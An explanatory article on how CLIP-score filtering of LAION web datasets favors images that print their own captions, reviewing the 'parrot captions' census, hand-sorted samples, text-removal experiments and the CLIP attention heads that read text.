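# How CLIP-score filtering of web datasets favors images that contain their own captions

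## How CLIP scores are used to filter web image-text datasets

CLIP-score filtering is used to build large datasets of captioned images from the web. A crawler collects images and the text that web pages attach to them, and these image-text pairs form the pool. A pretrained model called CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) then scores how well the image and text in each pair match, and the dataset's makers discard every pair that scores below a chosen threshold.

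The best-known datasets of this kind come from LAION, a non-profit research organization. It published LAION-400M in 2021, with about 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B in 2022, with 5.85 billion. The English part of LAION-5B has 2.32 billion pairs and is usually called LAION-2B. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on subsets of it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the LAION family the most common choice for replicating CLIP, since OpenAI never released CLIP's training data.

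Text visible in an image can raise its CLIP score. If a book cover shows a title and the caption gives the same title, CLIP can match the two by the printed words, whatever else the cover depicts. Anyone who audits or trains on a dataset filtered by CLIP score needs to know how often this happens and how much it affects which pairs pass the filter.

### Where the pairs come from

The HTML tag for an image on a web page can include alternative text, or alt text, to display when the image cannot load. Screen readers read it aloud to visually impaired users, and search engines can use it to index the page. Alt text also gives dataset builders billions of free captions, whereas MS-COCO, a dataset for which people wrote the captions, has only 330,000 image-text pairs.

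People don't write alt text to train vision models, so it is often noisy. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) mentions search-engine spam, incoherent lists of keywords and otherwise corrupt text. Boilerplate that a site repeats under every picture is also common. Photo-sharing sites have similar problems. OpenAI's researchers found that many titles in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items, were just camera file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG. Keeping only the images with a title or description in natural English left them with 15 million. Anyone who wants billions of usable pairs therefore has to identify automatically which texts match their images.

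### How CLIP scores a pair

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They searched public web sources for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query.

CLIP has two halves. An image encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, a vector, and a text encoder does the same for the caption. A further learned step brings both vectors to the same number of dimensions and scales them to length one. For two such vectors *u* (image) and *v* (text), the cosine similarity is simply their dot product:

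$$s = u \cdot v$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. This number is the CLIP score.

The score's meaning comes from CLIP's training, in which the model receives a batch of image-caption pairs and learns to match each caption to its image. The table shows a batch of three pairs. The captions are from LAION-5B, but the scores are made up for illustration.

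| | "sun snow dog" | "Green Apple Chair" | "Color Palettes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in snow | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Apple-shaped chair | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Chart of colors | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and training tries to raise those three scores relative to the other six. Write *s*<sub>ij</sub> for the score of image *i* with caption *j*, *N* for the number of pairs in the batch, and τ for a positive number called the temperature. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is then

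$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of the right caption given the image, computed along a row of the table, and the second is the probability of the right image given the caption, computed down a column. In the dog's row, dividing the three scores by τ = 0.07 gives 4.29, 2.57 and 2.14, whose exponentials are about 72.7, 13.1 and 8.5. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 72.7/94.3, or 0.77, and contributes 0.26 to the loss before averaging. The loss averaged over all three rows and all three columns is also about 0.26. If all nine scores were equal, it would be log 3, or 1.10.

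The temperature sets how much a small gap in score matters. At 0.07, the gap of 0.12 between the dog's right caption and the runner-up makes the right one 5.6 times as probable. At 0.01, the same gap makes it about 163,000 times as probable. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,768 candidate captions. At a low temperature, the right caption only has to score slightly higher than the others, which it can do at almost any score level. This helps explain why a good match can score around 0.3, far below 1.

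CLIP's training loss depends only on differences between scores within a batch, so adding 0.1 to every score would not change it. Training therefore doesn't set an absolute score that counts as a match. A filter needs one because it grades each pair separately, so someone has to choose the cutoff by looking at examples. The loss also doesn't specify what in the image should identify the caption, which could be the shape of a chair or the word "chair" on a label.

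### The LAION pipeline

LAION starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008, whose recent snapshots each cover about 3 billion pages. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues extracted every image tag with alt text from the archive's metadata files. A language detector then sorted the texts into English, another language, or no detectable language. The last group is mostly short strings such as product names and places.

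About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images from their original addresses. The team dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with images that were redundant, too large or possibly malicious. It relied on the CLIP score alone to judge whether the text and image belonged together.

Schuhmann and colleagues computed the scores with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a fairly small CLIP model, for English pairs and a multilingual CLIP model of the same size for the rest. OpenAI had not yet released its larger models when the work began. They expected that the larger ViT-L/14 would have produced a cleaner dataset, and they accepted that a dataset curated with CLIP inherits CLIP's flaws and biases. The threshold removed around 90 percent of roughly 50 billion pairs. No other step in the pipeline has a comparable reported figure, and the biases of one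 small model matter because this step removed so much of the data.

LAION released the result as a list of links, without images. Each row holds an identifier, the image's address, the caption, the image's height and width, the CLIP score, and automatic estimates of whether the image has a watermark or is unsafe for work. An auditor can therefore read the score that decided a pair's inclusion directly from the file. This is better than recomputing it from the image vectors that LAION also published for LAION-5B, because LAION made those vectors later with a different model, ViT-L/14, which gives different scores.

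The images are harder to get because links stop working and LAION offers no archive. LAION also did not save its raw data, so nobody can compare LAION-5B with the exact pool it came from. Research on what CLIP filtering excludes has turned to DataComp, a later benchmark for dataset filtering that includes an unfiltered pool called CommonPool. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) is one such study.

### Which threshold?

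LAION used different CLIP-score thresholds for LAION-400M and LAION-5B. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *LAION-400M* that they dropped all pairs scoring below 0.3, a threshold they had chosen by human inspection. The LAION-5B paper gives 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others, and repeats both figures in its datasheet. Some sources give 0.281, which is incorrect for both datasets.

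| Dataset or subset | Scoring model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | CLIP | 0.30 |
| LAION-5B, English (LAION-2B) | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.28 |
| LAION-5B, other languages | Multilingual ViT-B/32 | 0.26 |
| LAION-5B, no language detected | Multilingual ViT-B/32 | 0.26 |

The confusion comes from secondary sources. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) quotes 0.3 in a passage that covers both datasets, and a reader could easily apply it to LAION-5B. *T-MARS* (2023), a paper about filtering out images that are mostly text, gives 0.281 for LAION-400M, which disagrees with LAION's own account. The difference matters when the filter discards most of the pool, since a great many pairs may score between 0.281 and 0.3. Anyone with the metadata can check the thresholds by looking up the lowest score in each subset.

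LAION scored the other languages with a different model, and as the loss formula shows, training does not put two models' scores on a common scale. The lower threshold for those languages, 0.26 instead of 0.28, therefore does not mean that LAION filtered them more leniently. Claims about the effect of the 0.28 threshold apply only to the English subset.

### Withdrawal and re-release

The original version of LAION-5B is no longer available. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) announced on December 19 that it was taking its datasets down while it checked them.

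LAION released the replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. It had compared the dataset's links with lists of hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel, and removed 2,236 matches (LAION, 2024). The dataset comes in two versions, "research" and "research-safe", and the second leaves out most of the pornographic content. Users apply for access through Hugging Face, and LAION urges anyone still using the old dataset to switch.

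LAION added no new links in the revision and describes both versions as subsets of the original. It removed pairs for safety and privacy, so the remaining pairs are still ones that CLIP selected in 2021 and 2022. LAION puts the new total at 5,526,641,167 pairs, some 320 million below the original 5.85 billion, but the safety filters it describes account for only 65 million removals in one version and 176 million in the other. A percentage measured on the old LAION-2B is probably close for the new one, but it would need to be measured again before being used in an audit.

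### CLIP reads, and the top of the ranking is full of print

Text spotting usually means detecting and reading words in an image, but for CLIP it means matching an image to a text by the words printed in the image. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported this ability when they introduced CLIP. They found that the model does well on digitally rendered text, which they described as common in its training data. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST test, however, it reached only 88 percent accuracy, worse than a simple classifier working on raw pixels.

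*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), by a second OpenAI team, showed that CLIP's ability to read text could mislead it. In a famous example of what the team called typographic attacks, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note reading "iPod" was stuck to it. According to The Decoder, the team worked with RN50x4, one of the smaller CLIP models, which has a different design from the ViT-B/32 that LAION later used as its filter. The example is therefore good evidence that CLIP models can favor a word over an object, but only indirect evidence about LAION's scores.

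*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He, et al., 2023) provides more direct evidence from the LAION-2B dataset itself. Lin and colleagues sorted its images into 4,000 clusters by visual similarity and ranked the image-caption pairs within each cluster by CLIP score. Their samples from the top 5 percent are mostly images with text in them, including book covers, posters, advertisements, screenshots of television shows and PowerPoint slides. The captions repeat the words in the image, sometimes nearly all of them, and Lin and colleagues named them parrot captions. The samples come from clusters where text is especially common, so they don't measure how common text is among the highest-scoring pairs overall. A separate count for the whole dataset found text in more than half of the images.

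## Counting how often images contain their own captions

Lin and colleagues used a program to read the text in almost two billion images from LAION-2B and compare it with the images' captions. Anyone auditing a similar dataset can repeat the procedure, but several of its details considerably affect the result.

### From an image to an overlap rate

Lin and colleagues first read the text in each image with DeepSolo (2022), which finds and reads text in a single pass. Many earlier systems located the text first and then passed each region to a second model. For each piece of text, DeepSolo returns an outline of the area and the characters inside it.

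The program then splits the caption and the image text into words and drops repeats, which leaves two sets. It counts the words that occur in both and divides by the number of words in the caption's set. If *C* is the set of caption words and *T* the set of words read from the image, the caption overlap rate is

$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

Lin and colleagues call this the Co-Emb. Text Rate, or CoTR. In one of their examples, the caption is "Be Mine Wall Clock" and the reader found "Be" and "Mine" in the image. Two of the four caption words match, so the rate is 0.5. The table shows the calculation for this caption and three others from Lin and colleagues.

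| Caption | Caption words found in the image | Overlap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Byron Wheelstand Contest 2017 | All four | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug | Best, Sheep, Trainer, Alive | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Be Mine Wall Clock | Be, Mine | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Denver Broncos Carbon Small Over Small Metal Acrylic Cut License Plate Frame | Denver, Broncos | 2/11 = 0.18 |

The last caption has twelve words, but "Small" occurs twice and counts once.

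Lin and colleagues misleadingly call the rate an IoU (intersection over union). An IoU divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the caption and image text combined, but their pseudocode divides by the number of words in the caption alone. If the clock shows only "Be Mine", both measures give 0.5, because the union is just the four caption words. If its face also had the numerals 1 to 12, the union would grow to 16 words and the IoU would fall to 0.125, while the overlap rate would stay at 0.5. Dividing by the caption alone is better for studying CLIP scores, because it shows how much of a caption a model could match by reading. But someone who reimplements the measure from its name will get lower figures, especially for posters and screenshots with a lot of other text.

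The pseudocode is simpler than the program Lin and colleagues probably ran. It splits text only at spaces, so it would treat the caption "how-to-make-bubbles-that-bounce" as one word, but they list six matching words for that image. It also has no step for capital letters or punctuation, so "Broncos" would not match "BRONCOS". An auditor has to set rules for splitting words and handling capitals and punctuation before counting, and publish them with the result.

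### The LAION-2B census

The census covered 1,985,284,122 images, about 335 million fewer than the number of pairs in LAION-2B. The gap is probably due in large part to dead links. The percentages in this table are calculated from the counts Lin and colleagues published.

| Group | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with image text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted | 1,985,284,122 | 100% | |
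| Image contains text | 1,083,896,427 | 54.6% | 100% |
| Image text includes at least one exact caption word | 663,600,432 | 33.4% | 61.2% |
| Image text includes no exact caption word | 420,295,995 | 21.2% | 38.8% |

If sharing one word with the text in the image is enough, a third of the captions are parrot captions. Text appears in many kinds of picture. Lin and colleagues merged their 4,000 clusters into 100 and found some images with text in every one, though the share varied widely.

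The overlap rate has two versions. Exact matching counts only identical words. Fuzzy matching also counts similar words, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. If text-recognition software misreads "Clock" as "Clack", the distance is 1.

| Overlap rate | All pairs | Pairs with image text |
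|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 15.42% | 28.24% |
| Fuzzy matching | 30.46% | 55.79% |

These percentages look like averages over pairs, in which a short caption has as much weight as a long one. If so, the average over all pairs should equal the average among pairs with image text multiplied by their share of the dataset, because pairs without image text have a rate of zero. The figures match, since 28.24 percent times 0.546 is 15.42 percent. Pooling all the words would normally give a different result. For example, if one caption has 2 of its 4 words in the image and another has none of its 12, the average of the two rates is 25 percent, but only 2 of the 16 words, or 12.5 percent, are in the images. Reading the census as the percentage of all caption words that appear in images is therefore slightly wrong.

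Parrot captions make up 61.2 percent of the pairs with text and account for all of the exact overlap, so their average rate of exact overlap is 28.24/0.612, or about 46 percent.

### Where "30 percent" and "90 percent" come from

Lin and colleagues summarize their census by saying that 30 percent of caption words are printed in the images. This is the rate for fuzzy matching across all of LAION-2B, and exact matching gives about half as much. The exact rate among images with text, 28.24 percent, also rounds to 30, so anyone quoting "30 percent" needs to specify either fuzzy matching over all pairs or exact matching over pairs with text.

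The claim about captions changed more. In the abstract of a December 2023 version, Lin and colleagues wrote that 90 percent of the captions of images with text "more or less parrot the visual text". By February 2024, they had replaced this in the abstract with the 30 percent figure for caption words. In the version published at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2024, they reported that "over 60%" of captions share a word with the text in their image.

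| | December 2023 version | ECCV 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with a shared word, among images with text | 90% | Over 60% |
| Parroting captions in the whole dataset, in the conclusion | Almost half | Almost 30% |
| Exact overlap rate, all pairs | 15.42% | 15.42% |
| Fuzzy overlap rate, all pairs | 30.46% | 30.46% |

Both versions report the same measured overlap rates. The ECCV version adds that 663.6 million pairs have an exact match, which supports the lower figure. It also says that the 60 percent of captions "precisely" repeat a word, so the 90 percent may have included fuzzy matches. The published tables can't confirm this because they give fuzzy results only as overlap rates, without a count of captions.

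The paper's conclusion changed with the count, from "almost half" to "almost 30 percent of the captions". If 90 percent of the captions of images with text were parrot captions, they would make up 49 percent of the dataset, which fits "almost half". The ECCV count gives 33 percent, so "almost 30 percent" is a little low. The 30 percent figure for caption words may have been applied to captions by mistake. The safest figure to cite is that 33 percent of captions share at least one exact word with the text in their image.

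### Five hundred pairs sorted by hand

In an independent check for *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues examined 500 random LAION pairs and sorted them into five categories by what in each image matched its caption.

| What matches the caption | Share | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, often because the image is missing | 3.7% | 18 |
| The picture, in an image without text | 46.7% | 234 |
| The picture, in an image that also has unrelated text | 9.8% | 49 |
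| Both the picture and the text | 19.1% | 96 |
| Only the text | 20.7% | 103 |

(The published shares and counts differ by about a tenth of a point in places.)

The last two categories add up to 39.8 percent, which is where the paper's figure of nearly 40 percent for LAION images with text that overlaps significantly with the caption comes from. The paper's introduction also gives around 40 percent as the share of images with any text, but that share is 49.6 percent based on the categories.

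The hand count distinguishes two cases that the overlap rate cannot. One image in the sample shows Superman along with the words "I can read: Superman", so either the drawing or the words could match the caption. On many book covers, only the printed title matches the caption. Both kinds of pair can have a high overlap rate, but a model can learn what the subject looks like only from the first.

How precise is a sample of 500? For a random sample of *n* pairs and a measured share *p*, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

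$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The share of images that contain caption text is 39.8 percent, with a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points (35.5 to 44.1 percent). The table compares the two counts. The margins of error cover only random sampling error, not misjudgments in sorting the images.

| | LAION-2B census | 500 pairs sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Any image text | 54.6% | 49.6% ± 4.4 |
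| Caption text in the image | 33.4% | 39.8% ± 4.3 |
| Image text, but no caption text | 21.2% | 9.8% ± 2.6 |
| Only the text matches the caption | Not measured | 20.7% ± 3.6 |

In the three rows with two figures, the census figure falls outside the margin, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The two groups may not have counted the same dataset. The training experiments in *T-MARS* use LAION-400M, and if the 500 pairs came from there, they had passed a higher threshold. The groups also counted different things. A person can match a logo to a caption despite a difference in spelling, and can ignore a shared "the", while a program comparing exact words misses the logo and counts the "the".

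Reading errors probably explain much of the gap in caption text. Maini and colleagues also ran an automatic test on their 500 pairs, which flagged an image if five consecutive characters of the text read from it matched the caption. From the rates they report, the test flagged about 170 of the 199 pairs with caption text and about 8 of the other 301. That is about 35.5 percent of all pairs, compared with 39.8 percent by hand and 33.4 percent in the census. The test used a different reader than the census, from the MMOCR software library, and a different matching rule, so it doesn't measure DeepSolo's errors. But it suggests that an automatic count of LAION is more likely to be too low than too high.

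The evidence that the 500 pairs represent LAION as a whole is weaker than Maini and colleagues suggest. They drew two more samples of 100 pairs and found shares within 2 to 3 points of the first sample's. But a sample of 100 has a margin of error of nearly 10 points at a share of 40 percent, so this agreement adds little evidence. They also argue that the automatic test flagged about the same proportion of the 500 as of the entire dataset. Yet they report that text matching removed only 13.6 percent of LAION in their training experiments, far below 35.5 percent. The best reason to trust the sample is still that the pairs were chosen at random.

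### Choices that move the result

Accepting near misses has the largest known effect on the count. Among images with text, fuzzy matching doubles the overlap rate from 28 to 56 percent. It is meant to compensate for a text-recognition model that misses or misspells words, but it can also match different words, such as "mine" and "wine" or "wall" and "ball", which differ by one letter. Lin and colleagues give no cutoff for how close two words must be. If reading errors alone explained the increase, exact matching would have to miss about half of the true matches.

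DeepSolo does better than that on Total-Text, a standard benchmark with 300 test images of text in real scenes. The setting chosen in *DeepSolo* found 82 percent of the pieces of text, and 94 percent of what it marked as text was correct. For finding and reading together, its F1 score, which combines the share of text recovered with the share of answers that are right, was 79 percent. These figures are only a guide, because Lin and colleagues ran a version with another image network and web images differ from street scenes. Still, they make it likely that a good part of the fuzzy increase comes from loose matching. The true overlap rate for all pairs is probably between 15 and 30 percent, and checking a few hundred fuzzy matches by hand would narrow that range.

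Lin and colleagues also found that words in an image that appear in its caption tend to be larger than the image's other words. If small words are harder for DeepSolo to read, many of the words it misses are small ones that the caption doesn't repeat.

Images crowded with text are a smaller problem. Lin and colleagues noticed that the text-reading program performs poorly on images with more than 100 words, which make up about 2 percent of the dataset, or roughly 40 million images. The experiments in *DeepSolo* use 100 candidate pieces of text per image, which would explain the poor performance. Even if the program misread every one of these images, the share of parrot captions in the whole dataset would change by at most about 2 percentage points. The error could be much larger in a dataset of scanned documents or slides.

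The reader may not work at all on other scripts. The models in *DeepSolo* distinguish either 37 or 96 character classes. Thirty-seven is just enough for 26 letters, 10 digits and a background class, and 96 is far too few for Chinese. The census covers only the English part of LAION-5B, which limits the problem, but automatic language detection is imperfect. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) counts 2,300,223 non-English captions among 13,775,512 in a LAION sample, or 17 percent. Many of those are presumably in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so the share in other scripts should be smaller. An auditor of LAION-5B's other subsets would need a different reader, such as the multilingual version of DeepSolo that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *DeepSolo++*.

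Common words, by contrast, inflate the count. A caption and an unrelated slogan can easily share "the" or "of", and the published rule counts that as a parrot caption. One remedy is to ignore a list of common words. Another is to pair each caption with the text from a different image in the same visual cluster and use the share that still match to estimate how often matches occur by chance. Lin and colleagues report neither adjustment, so an unknown number of the 663.6 million matches must be accidental.

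If a single shared word is enough to make a caption a parrot caption, longer captions tend to qualify more often because they have more chances to match. They also tend to have lower overlap rates because the shared words are divided by a larger total. A higher cutoff isn't automatically better. The Denver Broncos frame has a rate of only 0.18, yet the team's name may be what distinguishes it from every other license plate frame. Lin and colleagues found that many captions share just a few words with their image, while a large number appear there almost in full. The average of 46 percent for parrot captions combines these groups. An audit is more useful if it reports the share of captions with at least one word in the image, at least half of their words, and all of them.

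## Testing whether the CLIP score depends on the printed words

An image can contain its caption's words without getting its CLIP score from them. A photograph of a dog with "dog" written in one corner might score just as well without the word. To find out how much the words contribute, Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION-2B images and scored the pairs again. The average score fell by about 0.03 more than when they painted over comparable areas chosen without regard to the text.

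### Painting over the text

Lin and colleagues removed text from the images by filling in the areas that DeepSolo had outlined as text. They used the fast marching method, which works inward from the edge of each area and estimates each missing pixel from its neighbors. They made two versions of the images, one without any of the detected text and one without the words that also appear in the caption. If the "Be Mine" wall clock has numerals on its face, the first version loses both "Be Mine" and the numerals, while the second loses only "Be Mine". They scored each version against the original caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the model LAION had used to filter its English pairs.

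Painting over part of an image can lower its score even if the paint covers no text, because it may hide part of the object or leave a smear unlike anything in CLIP's training data. For each version, Lin and colleagues therefore made a control by painting over areas shaped like the text in other images.

| Images scored | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.3223 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.3358 |
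| All text painted over | 0.2974 |
| Control for all text | 0.3260 |
| Caption words painted over | 0.2993 |
| Control for caption words | 0.3341 |

The net effect of the text is the control's mean minus the mean after removal.

| | Drop from unaltered images | Drop in the control | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 0.0384 | 0.0098 | 0.0286 |
| Caption words only | 0.0365 | 0.0017 | 0.0348 |

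An effect of 0.029 or 0.035 is large for CLIP scores, since the thresholds for LAION-400M and LAION-2B are only 0.02 apart. The average image with text scores 0.056 above the LAION-2B threshold, and the text accounts for at least half of that margin.

Removing fewer words may have a larger net effect because the two averages may cover different pairs. About 39 percent of the images with text share no exact word with their caption, so they have no caption words to paint over. If Lin and colleagues included these pairs only in the all-text average, the pairs would lower it. The controls are also imperfect. A borrowed outline can land on caption words by accident, which understates the net effect, and this should happen more often with the larger areas of the all-text control. But text often sits on the object itself, such as the label on a bottle, while a borrowed outline may cover only background.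 In that case the net effect includes some damage to the picture. Both figures are best treated as estimates of roughly 0.03.

After the text is painted over, images that had text score 0.025 lower on average than images that never had any. Judging by the control, about 0.010 of this gap is probably damage from the painting. The rest probably arises because their pictures match the captions less well, which we would expect if the text had helped these pairs pass the filter.

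### What the averages leave open

Every pair in the experiment had already passed LAION's threshold. Filtering favors pairs whose printed text raised their score, so the average effect of that text is probably smaller in the unfiltered pool than in LAION-2B. The experiment also can't show how many pairs with printed text missed the threshold.

The average score after the text is removed is 0.2974, still above the 0.28 threshold, so the result does not show that a typical image with text would have failed without it. Lin and colleagues don't report the share of pairs that fall below 0.28 once their text is gone, and it can't be calculated from their plus-or-minus figures. Those figures probably describe how the averages vary among the 100 clusters of similar images. They are too small to describe individual pairs. The figure for unaltered images with text is ±0.0094, yet Lin and colleagues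 assembled a set of 3 million such pairs with an average of 0.376, which is above the mean by more than four times that amount.

Lin and colleagues also used the experiment to select training data, including that set of 3 million. For each pair, they subtracted the score after removal from the original score and called the result the relative score. They then drew sets of 3 million pairs, each with a different minimum relative score.

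| Drop when the text is removed | Mean original score, all text removed | Mean original score, caption words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rises) | 0.319 | 0.326 |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 0.354 |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.380 |

In the last row, the average score after removing all the text is at most 0.076. A pair in this set would need an original score of at least 0.58 to stay above the threshold without its text, so practically all of these pairs would fail. Three million pairs are only 0.15 percent of LAION-2B, but this is a minimum, because Lin and colleagues sampled a set of fixed size and did not count how many pairs qualified. In the table, the original score also rises with the dependence on text, so raising the threshold would not be a good way to remove the pairs that depend on text most.

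The first row shows that text can also lower a score. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the name "EMILY" on a bag interferes with CLIP's matching of the caption to the object it describes, and watermarks can do the same. Removing text also isn't always a fair test of whether CLIP's scores are based on the right content, because a brand logo or slogan may be what the caption is about, and painting over it removes real content.

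Words that DeepSolo missed remain in the supposedly text-free images, which makes the measured effect too small. Lin and colleagues found that the score usually dropped a little further when they removed all the text instead of just the caption words. They suggest that painting over a larger area destroys more of the picture, and that removing only the caption words may leave some behind because DeepSolo misread them or the matching rule missed them.

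Conceptual 12M (CC12M) can help show whether the effect depends on LAION's filtering, because the makers of this web dataset selected pairs by rules instead of CLIP scores. Removing all text from the images lowered the average score from 0.3021 to 0.2912, and removing the caption words lowered it to 0.2892. Only 37 percent of the images contain text. If the other images kept their scores, the drop per image with text was about 0.029 for all text and 0.035 for caption words. The comparable drops in LAION-2B, also without subtracting a control, were 0.038 and 0.037. Text thus seems to affect CLIP scores almost as much in a dataset that was not filtered by them. Lin and colleagues conclude that the captions in CC12M have less to do with the text in the images, but its overall drops of 0.011 and 0.013 are smaller than LAION's mainly because fewer of its images contain text.

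### Masking text in pairs sorted by hand

An average over a billion images mixes book covers with photographs that have a small watermark. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 image-caption pairs by hand for *T-MARS*, so text-only pairs, in which only the text in the image matches the caption, can be compared with pairs that have a matching picture and no text in the image.

Maini and colleagues located the text in the images with FAST, which detects text without recognizing the words. It therefore needs much less computation than DeepSolo but cannot single out caption words. They replaced each text area with the average color of the surrounding pixels and compared histograms of the CLIP scores before and after. The scores dropped significantly for the text-only pairs but stayed nearly the same for the pairs with a matching picture and no text.

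The histogram in the second result mainly shows that FAST rarely mistakes other things for text. If an image has no text, a perfect detector masks nothing and the score cannot change. The histogram doesn't show how much masking harms a picture, which Lin and colleagues' control measures with borrowed outlines.

The histograms have no published averages, but *T-MARS* also reports the result of ranking pairs by masked score and discarding the lower half. Only 7 percent of the text-only pairs remained, compared with 67 percent of the pairs that had a matching picture and no text. These are shares above the median, not above 0.28, so they can't supply the figure missing from Lin and colleagues. They do show that a book cover or similar image with its text masked usually ranks below an ordinary captioned picture. The sample is small, but the 60-point difference is too large to be chance.

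### Scoring a picture of a single word

The synthetic-word test measures how high a CLIP score text can achieve on its own, whereas removing text from an image measures how much the pair's score drops without it. Lin and colleagues rendered words in a fixed font on a blank background and scored each image against a caption containing the same words. For example, an image of the word "clock" has the caption "clock" but shows no clock.

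The test words come from the data rather than from random strings of letters. One list holds single words from LAION-2B captions, another holds single words found in both a caption and its image, and a third holds pairs of consecutive caption words. Each list is limited to the 400,000 most frequent entries. Every entry appears in black on white, black on gray, white on gray and white on black.

OpenAI's CLIP gave synthetic images containing only a single caption word an average score of 0.317, with a standard deviation of 0.030. This is almost as high as the average of 0.322 for LAION-2B pairs without text in the image. Most of the synthetic images would pass a threshold of 0.28, and the OpenCLIP model scored them even higher.

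Not all words score equally well. Lin and colleagues found three patterns:

| Property | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Length of a single word | Longer words score higher |
| Length of a word pair | Very long pairs score gradually lower |
| Frequency in captions | Rare words score slightly higher |

They suggest that the first pattern comes from CLIP's text encoder, which splits text into pieces called tokens. A long word may produce a more distinctive combination of them. The drop for very long pairs may mean that CLIP recognizes printed text word by word rather than as whole phrases. The effects of frequency and length are hard to separate because the rarer words in the list also tend to be longer. Separating them would require comparing common and rare words of the same length. Words from the second list, which people had already printed in images and repeated in captions, scored higher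 than caption words in general.

The size of the text seems to matter less than one might expect. Lin and colleagues compared the total area of the caption words with the CLIP score in the real images. Larger text did not usually bring a higher score, and removing small text sometimes changed the score considerably. They think the text's content and the image's resolution may matter more. An auditor who ignores small text, or discards only images mostly covered with text, will therefore miss some pairs whose scores depend on the printed words.

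The synthetic-word test measures how well CLIP matches printed words to captions under ideal conditions. The text is clean and the image contains nothing else, so the average score of 0.317 for matching words cannot be added to or subtracted from the score of a real photograph. The test also needs a baseline, because any image of plain text might get a moderate score with any short caption. An auditor can find how much of the average comes from matching the right word by also scoring each image against other words of similar length and reporting the difference.

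### The attention heads that read

Another approach is to switch off the parts of CLIP that process printed words, which leaves the image unchanged, unlike painting over it. This has become possible because researchers have traced much of that processing to a small number of components called attention heads.

The image encoders in these experiments are vision transformers, as is ViT-B/32. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes them through a series of layers. An extra element called the class token gathers information from the patches, and its final state becomes the image's vector. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the patches that determine how much information it copies from each one. If a head puts most of its weight on patches with letters, the model may use that head to read text.

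Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for such heads in five OpenCLIP models. They wrote a wrong label on images from ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They then trained two simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written label. Accuracy for the object improved gradually through the model, while accuracy for the label stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99 percent at the end.

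To find the responsible heads, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to the text area. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads stood out, all in the second half of the model. Attention alone doesn't prove that a head processes the text, so they also tested the heads by switching them off. They went through the heads from the highest score down, blocking each one's contribution to the class token and keeping it blocked if accuracy on the mislabeled images improved. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

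The table gives accuracy on mislabeled ImageNet-100 images. For the last column, the models were unmodified, but a text detector found the printed labels and a second program blurred them.

| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
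| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off at most 10.1 percent of the heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points, which is 67 to 92 percent of the improvement from blurring, depending on the model. These heads therefore carry most, but not all, of the misleading text's influence. Accuracy also rose by 12 to 17 points on 1,000 images that Hufe and colleagues had not used to choose the heads, which showed misleading words handwritten on sticky notes. On ordinary images, no model lost more than 1.7 points, and that largest loss was on a test of aircraft types.

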